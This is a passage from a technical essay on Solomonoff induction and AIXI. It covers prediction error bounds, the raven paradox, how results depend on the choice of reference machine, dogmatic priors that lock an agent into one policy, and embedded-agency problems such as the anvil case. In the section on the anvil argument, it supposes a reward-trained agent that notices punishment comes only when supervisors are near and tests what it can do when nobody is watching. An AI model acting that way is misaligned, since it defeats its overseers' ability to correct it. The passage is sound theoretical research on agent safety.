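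The inductor's record so far can tighten the limit on what remains. Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound on the expected errors still to come after $n$ readings:

$$\bigl(K(\mu\mid x_{1:n})+K(n)\bigr)\ln 2+O(1)$$

Here $K(\mu\mid x_{1:n})$ is the number of bits needed to describe the true law to someone who already has the readings. If a feed repeats one image whose description takes a million bits, the total bound is about 693,000 before any reading. After one copy of the image, the bound is a small constant, because "repeat that" now fully describes the feed. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* replaces these terms with a measure of complexity that never increases as the observed string grows, plus a term for how untypical that string is of the true law.

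Neither bound assumes that the future will resemble the past. If the camera will in fact replay its first hour starting at reading $T$, the description of the true law includes that change. If the change takes 40 bits to describe given the footage, it adds only about 28 to the bound.

#### When the rest of the feed is unpredictable

A robot's string seldom follows a deterministic law throughout. The casing switch may read "closed" every second while the camera films a busy street. In a random world, the usual bound limits the squares of the errors, and numbers can have an infinite sum although their squares do not: $1/t$ is an example. A different measure of error gives a better guarantee for the switch. Hutter bounds the expected sum of the squared Hellinger distances, which compare the square roots of the inductor's probabilities with those of the true ones. Suppose the true law makes "closed"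 certain at some step and the inductor gives it probability $p$ and "open" probability $1-p$. The distance at that step is

$$(1-\sqrt p)^2+(1-p)$$

and this is at least $1-p$, the size of the false alarm. So the expected total of the false alarms is also at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$.

However, $\mu$ now has to describe the street as well as the switch, and a description of everything that may pass a camera could be enormous. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) ask whether a simple pattern in some of the bits is enough by itself for Solomonoff induction to predict those bits. Their example is a classifier that separates black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but nobody knows a realistic probability distribution over films.

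It was already known that the error probability tends to zero on bits that a computable pattern fixes, provided one normalises the predictions. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the sum of these errors may nevertheless have no limit. This can happen even when the correct label is always 0, which is the case of a switch that always reads "closed". For infinitely many lengths $N$, there are inputs such that the total false alarm over $N$ labels is at least of order

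$$\frac{\log N}{(\log\log N)^2}$$

The sum of the errors grows slowly, and only for specially chosen inputs. The sum of the squared errors is finite, and its bound depends on the length of the program for the pattern, not on the inputs. A variant of the method that takes the inputs as given, instead of predicting them, keeps even the plain sum below a constant. A designer who cares mainly about the switch therefore has some reason to take the street as given instead of having the method predict it.

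### When a reassuring reading lowers confidence

One might still expect every quiet reading to help a little. A version of this expectation is called Nicod's criterion, after Jean Nicod: seeing an F that is a G should raise one's belief that all Fs are Gs. For example, seeing a black raven should support "all ravens are black". The criterion leads to a paradox because "all ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so seeing a green apple should support it too.

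Leike and Hutter show that Solomonoff induction violates Nicod's criterion. In their set-up, each percept is one of four symbols, which stand for a black raven, a non-black raven, a black non-raven, and a non-black non-raven. $H$ is the hypothesis that no non-black raven ever appears, and its weight is the total weight of all programs that never print the symbol for one.

The first example uses an artificial prior that gives probability 1/2 to an endless run of things that are neither black nor ravens, 1/4 to an endless run of black ravens, and slightly less than 1/4 to one black raven followed by non-black ravens forever. The small remainder goes to the universal prior. Belief in $H$, the hypothesis that all ravens are black, starts at 75% or more. If the remainder is 1%, seeing a black raven lowers that belief to 53% or less. The black raven is consistent with $H$, but it rules out the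 endless run of things that are neither black nor ravens, which gave $H$ most of its support.

Their general proof sorts all programs that fit the past into five groups, according to what they do at the current step:

| What the program does now | Never prints a non-black raven | Prints one at some time |
|---|---|---|
| Prints the wrong symbol | $A$ | $B$ |
| Prints the right symbol | $C$ | $D$ |
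| Stops printing for ever | $E$ | none |

The letters stand for total weights. Before the observation, the odds on $H$ are $A+C+E$ to $B+D$, and afterwards they are $C$ to $D$. Comparing the two odds by cross-multiplying shows that belief in $H$ rises exactly when $BC>AD+DE$ and falls exactly when $BC<AD+DE$.

For a computable sequence in which $H$ is true, the belief in $H$ falls infinitely often because of the programs in group $E$. Leike and Hutter describe one that copies the true sequence past some simple number $n$. Before it prints the symbol for step $t$, it searches for a description of $t$ that is shorter than $\log_2 t$ bits. If $t has no such description, the search never ends and the program prints nothing more. This program is short because it contains $n$ but not the step at which it will stall. Stalled programs count in favour of $H$, since they never print a non-black raven.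 The next observation eliminates them, and at some steps $H$ loses more support this way than it gains elsewhere.

Normalising the predictions, as Solomonoff did, removes group $E$, so the comparison is then between $AD$ and $BC$. On a computable sequence, $A$ and $B$ stay within a constant factor of each other, $C$ stays above a fixed level, and $D$ tends to zero. So from some step on, every observation that fits $H$ raises the belief in $H$.

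The proofs about ravens need only a computable sequence and, at every step, some surviving programs that support the hypothesis and some that contradict it. They therefore also apply to the hypothesis "the casing switch will never trip". Without normalisation, infinitely many readings of "closed" will make the robot slightly less sure of it. The robot's confidence still converges to one, so these decreases must become smaller. The result is less definite for random sequences. In Leike and Hutter's example, the competing terms shrink at the same rate, and whether confidence rises or falls depends on the reference machine and on chance.

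A harmless but unexpected reading can lower the inductor's belief in $H$, even with normalisation. Suppose the true sequence is computable, contains no non-black raven, and keeps showing things other than black ravens. Leike and Hutter prove that at some step, seeing a black raven instead of the actual observation would lower the belief in $H$, with or without normalisation. A program that has just departed from the established pattern needs only a few more bits to go on to print a non-black raven. Similarly, a strange but harmless frame after years of routine can reasonably reduce the robot's confidence that the feed will stay sound.

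#### Is this a fault in the method?

Leike and Hutter blame Nicod's criterion. They use an example by the statistician I. J. Good with two possible worlds. One has 100 black ravens and a million other birds, and the other has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird drawn at random turns out to be a black raven, which is about ten times as likely in the second world. If the two worlds were equally probable beforehand, the probability that all ravens are black falls from 50% to about 9%.

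The philosopher Carl Hempel, who formulated the paradox, thought that one should judge the criterion with no background information, as *On Nicod's Condition, Rules of Induction and the Raven Paradox* (2013) reports. He would therefore object to examples like Good's, which supplies a lot of it. The article also argues that one can refute any rule of induction with unrestricted background knowledge, which makes Good's success less impressive.

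Hempel's answer has less force against Solomonoff induction, which starts with no data. But the artificial prior that works at the very first observation corresponds to a specially chosen reference machine. The theorems that hold for every machine concern what happens after a history of observations, which a defender of Hempel could call background information. Leike and Hutter have the stronger argument about the robot, because a robot that has been running for a year has a history.

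### Defect or open-mindedness?

One reason to keep some weight on tampering is Epicurus's principle that we should retain every explanation that fits the evidence. This matters in practice because Bayesian updating multiplies weights, so a hypothesis with weight zero stays at zero whatever happens. An inductor that gave zero weight to "normal until $T$, then altered" could not learn that the alteration had occurred. If it instead gave that hypothesis odds of $2^{-40}$ relative to "normal", 40 bits of evidence would bring the two level. For example, 40 frames would be enough if the hypothesis gave each one twice the probability that "normal" does.

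Many hypotheses with this form are also true. "The camera works until its battery runs out" predicts a future departure, just as a sabotage hypothesis does. Certainty would therefore be a mistake even without a saboteur. Rathmanner and Hutter show that an appealing requirement on the prior leads to this mistake. The requirement is that the prior's conclusions never depend on how possible observations are grouped, for example on whether non-black ravens are recorded as one category or split into white and coloured. If this must hold for every grouping, a predictor that has seen only ones gives the next one probability 1, which they call unacceptably overconfident.

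A long record of sound readings is evidence against some kinds of tampering but not others. It counts against hypotheses in which the sensor fails at something like a constant rate, which is what people usually have in mind when they trust a sensor with a long record. The inductor includes these hypotheses too. But a million sound readings don't count against the claim that the camera will fail at reading 1,873,204, because none of them tested it. A critic who objects that a good record should earn trust here too is partly confusing these kinds of tampering.

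The complaint about speed is harder to answer. The robot's makers can know that the total weight of all future departures, $D(t)$, will approach zero as the robot collects quiet readings. They may also want to know how many readings it takes for $D(t)$ to drop below one in a thousand, one in a million, and so on, but no program can compute the correct number for every threshold. Such a program would give a computable function that falls steadily to zero and always stays above $D(t)$, which the argument about $m(t)$ rules out.

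The size of the doubt is also open to criticism, because the odds of $2^{-40}$ come from the length of a description, not from any study of tampering. A saboteur, or a being that runs a simulation, may have reasons to prefer one date to another. An inductor whose data include information about sabotage can estimate the odds better, because that information changes which continuations of its string have short descriptions. Until it has such information, the odds depend only on the choice of description language.

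Future learning is no reason to keep weight on tampering that would never change a reading, because no evidence of it could ever arrive. Keeping the hypothesis also does not make predictions worse, since it predicts exactly what "normal" does. A pure predictor can ignore the difference, but an agent that cares about the corridor itself, not only the picture of it, may not be able to.

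## How far does that weight depend on the choice of programming language?

The odds of $2^{-40}$ for tampering at reading $T$ came from counting program bits, and a different programming language would give a different count. Solomonoff induction can use any universal machine as its reference machine. A theorem limits how much this choice matters, but the limit is much more useful for predictions than for the odds of tampering.

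### The invariance theorem

Let $U$ and $V$ be two universal machines. Since $U$ can run any program, it can run an interpreter that imitates $V$. Put that interpreter in front of any program for $V$, and $U$ will produce the same output. So a description on $U$ never needs to be longer than the one on $V$ by more than the length of the interpreter. The same holds in the other direction. If the longer of the two interpreters has $c$ bits, then

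$$|K_U(\nu)-K_V(\nu)|\le c\quad\text{for every hypothesis }\nu$$

The constant depends on the two machines but not on the hypothesis. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) notes that the choice of machine is usually ignored because most inequalities in this field hold only up to an additive constant anyway.

Sterkenburg points out that it matters whether we choose the machines or the string first. If we fix two machines and then let a string grow, the difference between its description lengths on the two machines, divided by the length of the string, goes to zero. But if we fix the string first, we can find two machines whose description lengths for it differ by as much as we like.

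If switching programming languages changes a hypothesis's description length by $c$ bits, its initial weight changes by a factor of $2^c$. The odds between two hypotheses can change by a factor of up to $4^c$, because the new language may make one description $c$ bits shorter and the other $c$ bits longer.

### The same camera on two machines

In the earlier example, "the camera works normally" takes 1,000 bits on machine $U$, and "the camera works normally until reading $T$, and then replays its first hour" takes 40 bits more. We can build another machine, $V$, that treats the first bit of every program as an instruction about the feed. If the bit is 0, $V$ runs the rest of the program as $U$ would. If it is 1, $V$ does the same until reading $T$ and then replays the first hour. $V$ is universal because it can run any program for $U$ with a 0 added to the front.

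On $V$, both hypotheses take 1,001 bits, so the odds between them are even. This is consistent with the theorem because one description has grown by only 1 bit and the other has shrunk by 39.

Suppose a million quiet readings arrive before $T$ and eliminate every other hypothesis. An inductor that uses $U$ now gives tampering a probability of about one in a trillion, while one that uses $V$ gives it one half. Both make the same predictions for every reading before $T$, and within a few frames after $T$ they also agree about the replay. The choice of machine adds few prediction errors, because by the earlier bound for deterministic feeds, 40 extra bits of description allow at most 55 extra wrong bets in an infinite lifetime.

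Suppose instead that a first bit of 1 means "somebody intercepts the camera's signal and passes on every bit unaltered". $U$ needs 40 bits to add the interceptor, and $V$ still needs only one. No reading can show whether the interceptor is there, because the readings are the same either way. If the method sums over programs, so that the interceptor has a weight of its own, the odds of an interceptor against none therefore stay at $2^{-40}$ on $U$ and at 1 on $V$, however much data arrives. The machine's influence on the odds between hypotheses that agree about all the data is permanent, even though more data removes its influence on predictions of a computable source.

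One reply is to reject any prediction that depends on the machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) builds a theory on the same probability measures but accepts only predictions that hold for every universal machine. For example, on every machine the probability of another 1 approaches certainty as a run of 1s grows. This rule is sensible, but under it the theory gives no value for the interceptor's probability.

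### Agreement without a date

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains why predictions on different machines converge. By the invariance theorem, each machine's prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other's gives it, so neither prior rules out anything the other allows. The Blackwell-Dubins theorem then implies that, with probability one, their largest disagreement about any event in the string shrinks to zero as they see more data. This includes events with no time limit, such as "the feed will change some day". There are exceptions with probability zero. According to Sterkenburg, every pair of these predictors has some sequences on which their predictions never converge.

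The theorem doesn't establish when the inductors on $U$ and $V$ will agree. Until $T$, the probabilities they assign to a replay ever starting differ by almost 50 percentage points, and $T$ may come after any camera has stopped working.

Neth connects this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and no one has yet. Every emerald observed so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second implies that the next one will be blue. Preferring green because it is simpler works only on what Neth calls a natural machine. On a "gruesome" machine, "all emeralds are grue" has the shorter program. The hypothesis that the camera will start a replay at $T$ has the same form as "grue", and $V$ is a gruesome machine. Neth grants for the sake of argument that long-run convergence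 gives the method some objectivity, but finds that it gives no reason to prefer green to grue after a finite number of emeralds.

### How little trust in induction is enough?

Yudkowsky is more optimistic. He argues in *You only need faith in two things* that almost any prior will do, provided it doesn't give "induction works" a super-exponentially tiny probability. (The second thing is a mathematical assumption about very large infinite numbers and has no bearing on the camera.) He considers an anti-inductive prior, under which a pattern that has held so far will probably break next time. This prior predicts badly at every step on orderly data, so updating soon reduces its weight.

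A commenter illustrates the argument with two rival priors, Solomonoff's and a fair coin. Suppose somebody gives Solomonoff induction odds of only $2^{-100}$ relative to the coin, and a 50-bit program generates the feed. After $n$ bits, the coin assigns the data probability $2^{-n}$, while Solomonoff's prior assigns them at least $2^{-50}$. The odds are now at least $2^{n-150}$, so 151 bits are enough to favour induction. The robot's camera delivers that many in less than a ten-millionth of a second. The coin stays favoured only if the prior odds on induction are smaller than roughly $2^{-N}$, where $N$ is the total number of bits that will ever arrive.

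Another commenter objected with a different rival hypothesis. Suppose someone gives 99% to "the sun rises every day until day $X$" and 1% to Solomonoff induction. Sunrises before $X$ don't lower the first hypothesis's weight relative to the second, so induction doesn't quickly take over. Someone replied in the same discussion that this person still expects the sun to rise on almost every day up to $X$, and so makes few errors. To keep making errors, they would need a new date each time the last one failed, and a prior that favoured all those dates would give induction only a super-exponentially small weight.

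Both sides are right, because the reply is about what happens next, while the objection is about what might happen some day. A third commenter showed why the objection can matter. Suppose a man is 99% sure that on 1 January 2050 God will send everyone who ever lived to hell, unless he joins a monastery and gives up all contact with the world. He will make at most one error, but he can't discover it until he has spent his life in the monastery. The defender conceded that an agent with something to lose needs more than a bound on its errors.

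### A prior that keeps AIXI from exploring

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a threat of this kind can control AIXI. Take any computable policy $\pi$ (a rule that fixes the action after every history), such as "stay at the charging dock". Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives zero reward for ever after the first departure from it. Then, for some small $\varepsilon$, form the new mixture

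$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This mixture still gives every computable environment positive weight, so, like $\xi$, it is a universal mixture. Leike and Hutter call it a dogmatic prior.

While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give every percept the same probability, so the weight of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is about 99% for $\varepsilon=0.01$. If total future reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, departing from $\pi$ earns 0 in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, slightly less than 0.01. AIXI therefore keeps to $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to bring more than 0.01. A robot with this prior would never leave its dock to check whether somebody was holding a screen in front of the lens, so it would never learn that leaving doesn't forfeit its future reward.

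A dogmatic prior can harm even simple prediction. Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the prior keeps it following a policy that gets only every third bit right. Its average reward is then 1/3, which is worse than random guessing. AIXI does well if it maximizes only the next reward, because later punishments then don't affect its choices.

Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. The first $m$ bits of every program scramble the agent's actions. Every action has the same expected reward when averaged over all the ways of scrambling, so every policy is optimal.

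These priors undermine two claims that AIXI is optimal. Legg–Hutter intelligence scores a policy by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if it uses the same machine as the test, but it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the machines differ. On some machines, a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

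AIXI is also Pareto optimal on every machine, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, because wherever another policy first acts differently, some environment rewards the original policy forever and gives the other nothing. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

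With extra exploration, Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp approaches the best achievable value on average, whichever universal machine is chosen. To do so, it must sometimes take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, because no higher value is achievable from there.

### Is there a natural machine?

Requiring a short interpreter in each direction between a candidate and some ordinary machine would not reliably exclude machines like $V$ as unnatural. Leike and Hutter calculate that the interpreter needed to run ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes at most $\lceil-\log_2\varepsilon\rceil$ bits, which is 7 for $\varepsilon=0.01$. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe the policy $\pi$, but some policies, such as "do nothing", have short descriptions. The test also needs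 an ordinary machine to measure from, so someone still has to choose a machine.

Markus Müller tried in 2010 to avoid choosing a language by weighting machines according to how briefly they can simulate one another. Those weights don't exist, because the process meant to produce them never settles. Averaging over all universal machines doesn't remove the choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* proves that such a mixture yields the same class of priors as ordinary Solomonoff induction, so somebody still has to choose the machines' weights.

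*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one minimal machine as a Schelling point, an option people settle on because it stands out. They could still write programs in their own languages and count the interpreters as background information. The paper argues that the choice of machine matters little if the constants stay small. That is reasonable for error bounds, but not for the odds of tampering. A 40-bit constant is small next to a 1,000-bit description, yet it changes those odds by a factor of about a trillion. Agreeing on a machine would give everyone the same odds, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to believe those odds are right.

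### Neth's dilemma

Critics object that Solomonoff induction depends on the choice of programming language and that it is incomputable. Defenders usually answer the first objection by saying that predictions based on different languages converge as data accumulate, and the second by pointing to computable approximations. Neth argues that they can't use both answers.

Every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, by Putnam's argument. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, in which case the theorem by Blackwell and Dubins doesn't apply to them. Neth cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior allows something another rules out, the first must give positive probability to polarisation, in which shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement. For example, suppose one prior models each reading of the casing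 switch as a fair coin flip, and another gives half its weight to that model and half to "always closed". If the switch always reads "closed", the probability that it always will approaches one under the second prior but stays at zero under the first.

If we accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences, they will all exclude some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid. An anonymous referee suggested that a person might hold the ideal prior and use approximations only for calculation, but Neth doubts that any physical agent can hold a prior it cannot compute.

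His argument shows only that convergence is not guaranteed. Two approximate mixtures both converge on the process that generates the data if both include it, but they can fail to converge if one leaves it out. Suppose an approximation includes only programs of up to 1,020 bits. On $U$, it includes the normal camera but excludes the replay at $T$, which takes 1,040 bits. On $V$, it includes both. If the replay starts, the approximation on $V$ learns this within a few frames, but the one on $U$ never can. The choice of machine can therefore determine whether a real program gives a tampering hypothesis any weight.

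### Does the universe have to be computable?

The convergence results assume that a computable process generates the percepts. Sterkenburg examines a defence that drops this assumption and relies instead on the claim that any prediction method people can actually use is computable. The mixture would then only need to predict nearly as well as every computable predictor, whatever the data, and the log-loss bound shows that it does. Sterkenburg compares this to Hans Reichenbach's argument that induction will succeed if any method can.

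Suppose two detectors report the same sequence, and no program can predict that sequence better than a coin flip. The inductor will do no better than a coin flip on the first detector. But it will learn to predict the second, because there is a computable rule that gives even odds for the first detector's report and then copies that report for the second.

Sterkenburg objects that the mixture is not itself computable, so if only computable methods count as usable, the method that matches them all is not usable. The mathematician Leonid Levin widened the class to include everything that a program can approximate from below, which includes the universal mixture. But Sterkenburg proves that no program can approximate the mixture's predictions from below, and widening the class again fails for the same reason it failed against the saboteur with the rigged sensor. Sterkenburg concludes that no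 prediction method can be universal.

Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard" for real systems to approximate. Sterkenburg finds this advice nearly empty. Any computable method counts as an approximation on some machine with some limit on running time, and every approximation loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. He thinks the advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

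*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) partly answers this for a predictor trained to imitate the mixture on one machine. If we test it on sources drawn from another machine's prior, its average extra error is at most of order $c+4^c\eta$, where $\eta$ measures how far the trained predictor is from the mixture. This bound is useful when the machines are close, but for $c=40$ the factor $4^c$ is about $10^{24}$, so the training would have to be almost perfect. The bound also applies only to the average error over sources, so it doesn't exclude the individual failures that Neth describes.

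Even a perfect score against every computable predictor would leave the interceptor's odds where the machine put them.

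## Can it represent itself as something that can be damaged or changed?

The tampering discussed so far affects the signal on its way to the inductor. A saboteur could instead open the robot's casing and alter the computer that makes the predictions. Solomonoff induction can represent tampering with the signal as a program. But none of its programs contains the calculation that weighs them, so it cannot represent damage to that calculation as damage to itself. Critics think this could lead an agent like AIXI to destroy itself. Defenders think such an agent could learn to avoid harm as other learners do, and researchers have since designed versions that also predict their own actions.

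### A player outside the game

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the dualistic model with a video-game player called Alexei. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into pixels. He can hold every possible game in his head and is uncertain only about which one he is playing. He never has to think about himself or his own brain.

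AIXI's hypotheses also all leave out the calculation that weighs them and picks its actions. They can easily represent input tampering, though. For example, one hypothesis could be the program for a normal corridor with an added instruction to print the first hour of readings again, starting at reading $T$.

Suppose that at $T$ somebody damages the robot's processor so that it weighs hypotheses wrongly. A program can describe a robot with a damaged processor, just as it can describe one with a cracked lens, and can output the percepts that would follow. But the formula for combining the programs' predictions stays the same no matter what the programs describe.

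This costs a pure predictor little, because its predictions don't affect what it sees. An agent has more to lose, because its plans depend on what it will do later. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write out the rule by which such an agent plans. With two steps left, it reduces to

$$\max_{a_1}\sum_{e_1}\max_{a_2}\sum_{e_2}\xi(e_1e_2\,\|\,a_1a_2)\,(r_1+r_2)$$

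Here $\xi(e_1e_2\,\|\,a_1a_2)$ is the mixture's probability for the percepts $e_1$ and $e_2$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards in those percepts. The second "max" assumes that, whatever happens at the first step, the agent will still be there at the second to choose the best action given what it has seen.

Suppose AIXI controls a robot that can pull a lever, which earns 1 point but drops an anvil on the robot's computer. One step later, a lamp lights up over one of two buttons, each equally likely, and pressing the lit button earns 10 points. An intact robot presses the lit button, but a crushed one always presses the left button, so it earns 5 points on average. Pulling the lever is therefore worth 6 points, and leaving it alone is worth 10. But if AIXI's hypothesis describes the lever, lamp and buttons correctly and treats the second press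 as AIXI's choice even after the anvil falls, the calculation still includes the full 10 points for pressing the lit button. It values pulling the lever at 1 + 10 = 11 points, so AIXI pulls it.

### The anvil argument

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents this criticism, taken largely from Yudkowsky, as a dialogue. Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, argues with Rob B, who speaks for the critics. Rob B's central claim is that AIXI cannot believe that damage to its body might corrupt its memories or stop its thinking, so it may drop an anvil on its own head.

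Xia first suggests giving the robot more data. A scanner could report the state of each of the robot's transistors, and the robot would learn how its hardware relates to its surroundings. Rob B replies that AIXI would predict the scanner's readings very well but remain just as sure that its future actions will follow from its present memories, because its equation assumes this. In the example, the robot might correctly predict that every transistor will read 0 after the anvil falls and still expect to press the lit button.

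Xia then suggests that a supervisor could lower the robot's reward a little whenever it starts to lift the anvil. Xia argues that a Solomonoff inductor that has received such warnings about eight deadly things should be good at recognising a ninth. Rob B sees three problems. The robot learns what its supervisors consider deadly, so it may not fear dangers they would miss. It learns to fear small, brief punishments, and it may suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom of the cliff. It will also notice that punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button, and it may test what happens when nobody is there.

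These objections are reasonable, but they apply to most agents that learn from a reward signal, while the claim about death is more specific to Solomonoff induction. Rob B argues that a program with a special rule for ending the sequence is longer than one without it, so AIXI would never strongly expect its experience to end after a lifetime of ordinary percepts. He compares this to a man who has burnt himself on his toaster several times. The man has good reason to expect another burn, but hardly any to expect the universe to end the next time he makes toast.

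This is partly mistaken, because the standard mixture already includes programs that print the past and then stop printing. These programs account for the missing probability described earlier, which some theorists interpret as the chance that the sequence ends. Rob B is right that they are usually longer than programs that continue the pattern. But the same is true of every program that later departs from a pattern, including the correct one about the robot's battery, and evidence can outweigh the extra length if the robot can get any.

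Defenders of AIXI add that it doesn't need a concept of its own death. "After the anvil, every percept is blank and every reward is the lowest possible" is an ordinary computable hypothesis, and it leads to the same choices as a belief in death. They also say that an unfamiliar danger can kill any learner. When Rob B remarked that humans don't drop anvils on their own heads, one reader replied that his children would have done the equivalent long ago if their parents hadn't watched them.

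AIXI also might not choose to drop the anvil, since it explores only when it expects that to increase its reward. Suppose its future is worth 0.8 if it leaves the anvil alone, on a scale where 1 is the most it could ever earn. Suppose it also assigns probability $p$ to the drop ending all reward, and $1-p$ to the drop leading to the best possible future. AIXI will then drop the anvil only if $1-p$ exceeds 0.8, which means $p$ must be below 20%.

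Nobody has proved that AIXI destroys itself, and no proof could cover every reference machine. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, described in the last section, can hold AIXI to any computable policy as long as AIXI expects more than a tiny reward from that policy. The policy could be "never touch the lever" or "pull the lever at the first opportunity". So whether AIXI avoids the anvil depends on the reference machine, and the dispute is about what it would do with an ordinary machine and sensible training.

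### Learning about damage from its effects

AIXI can get the right answer about the lever by misdescribing the damage. The hypothesis "after the anvil falls, both buttons work like the left one" is false, since the computer is broken and the buttons are fine. But AIXI can use it to calculate that pulling the lever is worth 6 points, which is correct. For any damage that changes the robot's actions in a computable way, there is a similar hypothesis in which the robot chooses as well as before but the environment changes the effects of its choices.

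Whether the robot could learn such a hypothesis before it is too late depends on which actions go into its record. Suppose its engineers hold a magnet near the processor for a few seconds at a time, and while the magnet is there the robot presses the left button whatever it has calculated. If the record contains the actual presses, each had its normal effect, so there is nothing to explain. The robot is then like a player whose clumsy friend briefly took over the controller, because the friend's bad moves reveal nothing about the rules of the game.

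The robot could instead work out what it would have chosen at each step and use that as its record. It would find that it chose the right button and saw its arm press the left one, and that this happens near magnets. Defenders of AIXI have proposed this second definition and shown that it handles such tampering correctly. Let $f(a'\mid a)$ be the probability that the tampering turns an intended action $a$ into $a'$, and let $\mu$ be the true environment. For a single step, define a new environment

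$$\mu_f(e\mid a)=\sum_{a'}f(a'\mid a)\,\mu(e\mid a')$$

The tampered robot in $\mu$ then receives every string of percepts with the same probability as an intact robot in $\mu_f$, because the tampered robot's intended actions depend only on its percepts, not on the actions that the tampering substitutes. If $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, $\mu_f$ is among AIXI's hypotheses. A robot that has seen a magnet garble its actions for a few seconds could therefore infer that an anvil would garble them permanently.

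The scanner that Rob B dismissed would help the robot predict when the buttons will malfunction, if the scanner's readings change whenever the magnet garbles the robot's actions. The robot still wouldn't believe that the transistors do its thinking.

This repair assumes that the robot still has a correct record of its percepts and can correctly recalculate its past choices. A real machine can only approximate those choices, and if it recalculates them with more computing time, it may arrive at better ones than it made. It might then mistake its own old errors for tampering. Through this mistake it might reach the useful belief that more computing power protects it, but nobody has shown that it would.

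Rob B also argues that humans can learn about death by watching others, because they think of themselves as one mind among many and so learn about themselves from what happens to other people. He argues that AIXI has no reason to class itself with the agents it observes. A reader of the dialogue suggested putting several robots in a room and letting each read the others' inputs. The robots would run AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. After an anvil fell on one robot, the others would read garbage from it and might decide to avoid anvils. Another reader objected that destroying one robot doesn't end the input of the others, so the survivors would receive its destruction as one more percept.

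The first reader has a good point about description length. A program that models the room can use one rule for all the robots. If exempting a particular robot takes 20 extra bits, the exemption starts out about a million times less likely than the general rule. But the program also has to specify what to print once the chip that supplied the robot's percepts has been crushed. It might print zeros, the last frame for ever, or nothing, and readings from other robots settle this only if their broken chips behave as this robot's would. Rob B thinks that simpler programs will always match the realistic one on past data and then predict something unrealistic. He doesn't prove this, and whether it is true would depend on the reference machine. Bensinger accepted in the discussion that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI eventually formed a conception of death.

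### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger's remedy is to have each hypothesis describe a universe with simple laws and add a bridge hypothesis, which identifies some of the physical events in that universe with the agent's percepts and computations. AIXI instead has a single fixed bridge, which equates its percepts with whatever the program prints. It cannot represent the possibility that the "3" it senses is the same thing as a particular row of bits inside a simulated computer.

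An ordinary program can already do part of this. To predict a camera's feed by simulating a world, it must find the right chip in that world and print that chip's output. Two programs might simulate the same corridor but read chips in different cameras. They are then rival bridge hypotheses about the robot's percepts, which can provide evidence for one over the other. A reader with a background in Bayesian statistics similarly argued under the dialogue that the predictions concern only the input, but the hypotheses can model a whole universe, including times when the agent isn't there.

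No program can locate the inductor's own reasoning in the world the program simulates. Critics have devised a case in which this matters. A robot will get a reward from a second robot if it moves to the right and then replaces its own code with the shortest program that does nothing. Suppose the first robot runs AIXItl, which searches for a good program and copies that program's outputs. It finds one that moves right and rewrites itself. AIXItl copies it by moving right and then outputting nothing, but AIXItl's own code is still running the search. It gets no reward, because copying a program's outputs brings the same reward only when the reward doesn't depend on the code.

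Defenders of AIXI answer that such inspections are rare and that people would do badly at them too, since nobody can rewrite their own neurons on request. AIXI may therefore still be a useful guide to most situations, but it does fail these inspections, and more data or better rewards wouldn't change that. There is much less support for the broader claim that an agent like AIXI must fail to protect itself.

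In the dialogue, Xia complains that bridge hypotheses are an informal idea whose flaws may not have shown up yet. Rob B calls this a completely reasonable worry.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

A more direct change keeps Solomonoff induction but applies the universal prior to the entire history $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, including the actions, which AIXI takes as given. Each hypothesis then has to predict what the robot does as well as what it sees. Wyeth and Hutter call an agent that plans with these predictions joint AIXI. They found that people usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail. They leave aside theories that depart further from AIXI, such as infra-Bayesian physicalism.

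In joint AIXI, the robot's actions count as evidence about the world. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In world A, the robot presses the left button with probability 0.9 and receives 1 point whichever button it presses. In world B, it presses left with probability 0.1 and receives 0 points whichever button it presses. AIXI expects half a point from either button. For joint AIXI, pressing left would be evidence for world A, so it expects 0.9 points from the left button and 0.1 from the right, and it presses left. This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the highest expected reward when the action itself is treated as evidence.

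Wyeth and Hutter show what turns this effect off. Suppose each hypothesis is a pair, one program for the agent's policy $\pi$ and one for the environment $\nu$, with a weight of

$$2^{-K(\pi)}\,2^{-K(\nu)}$$

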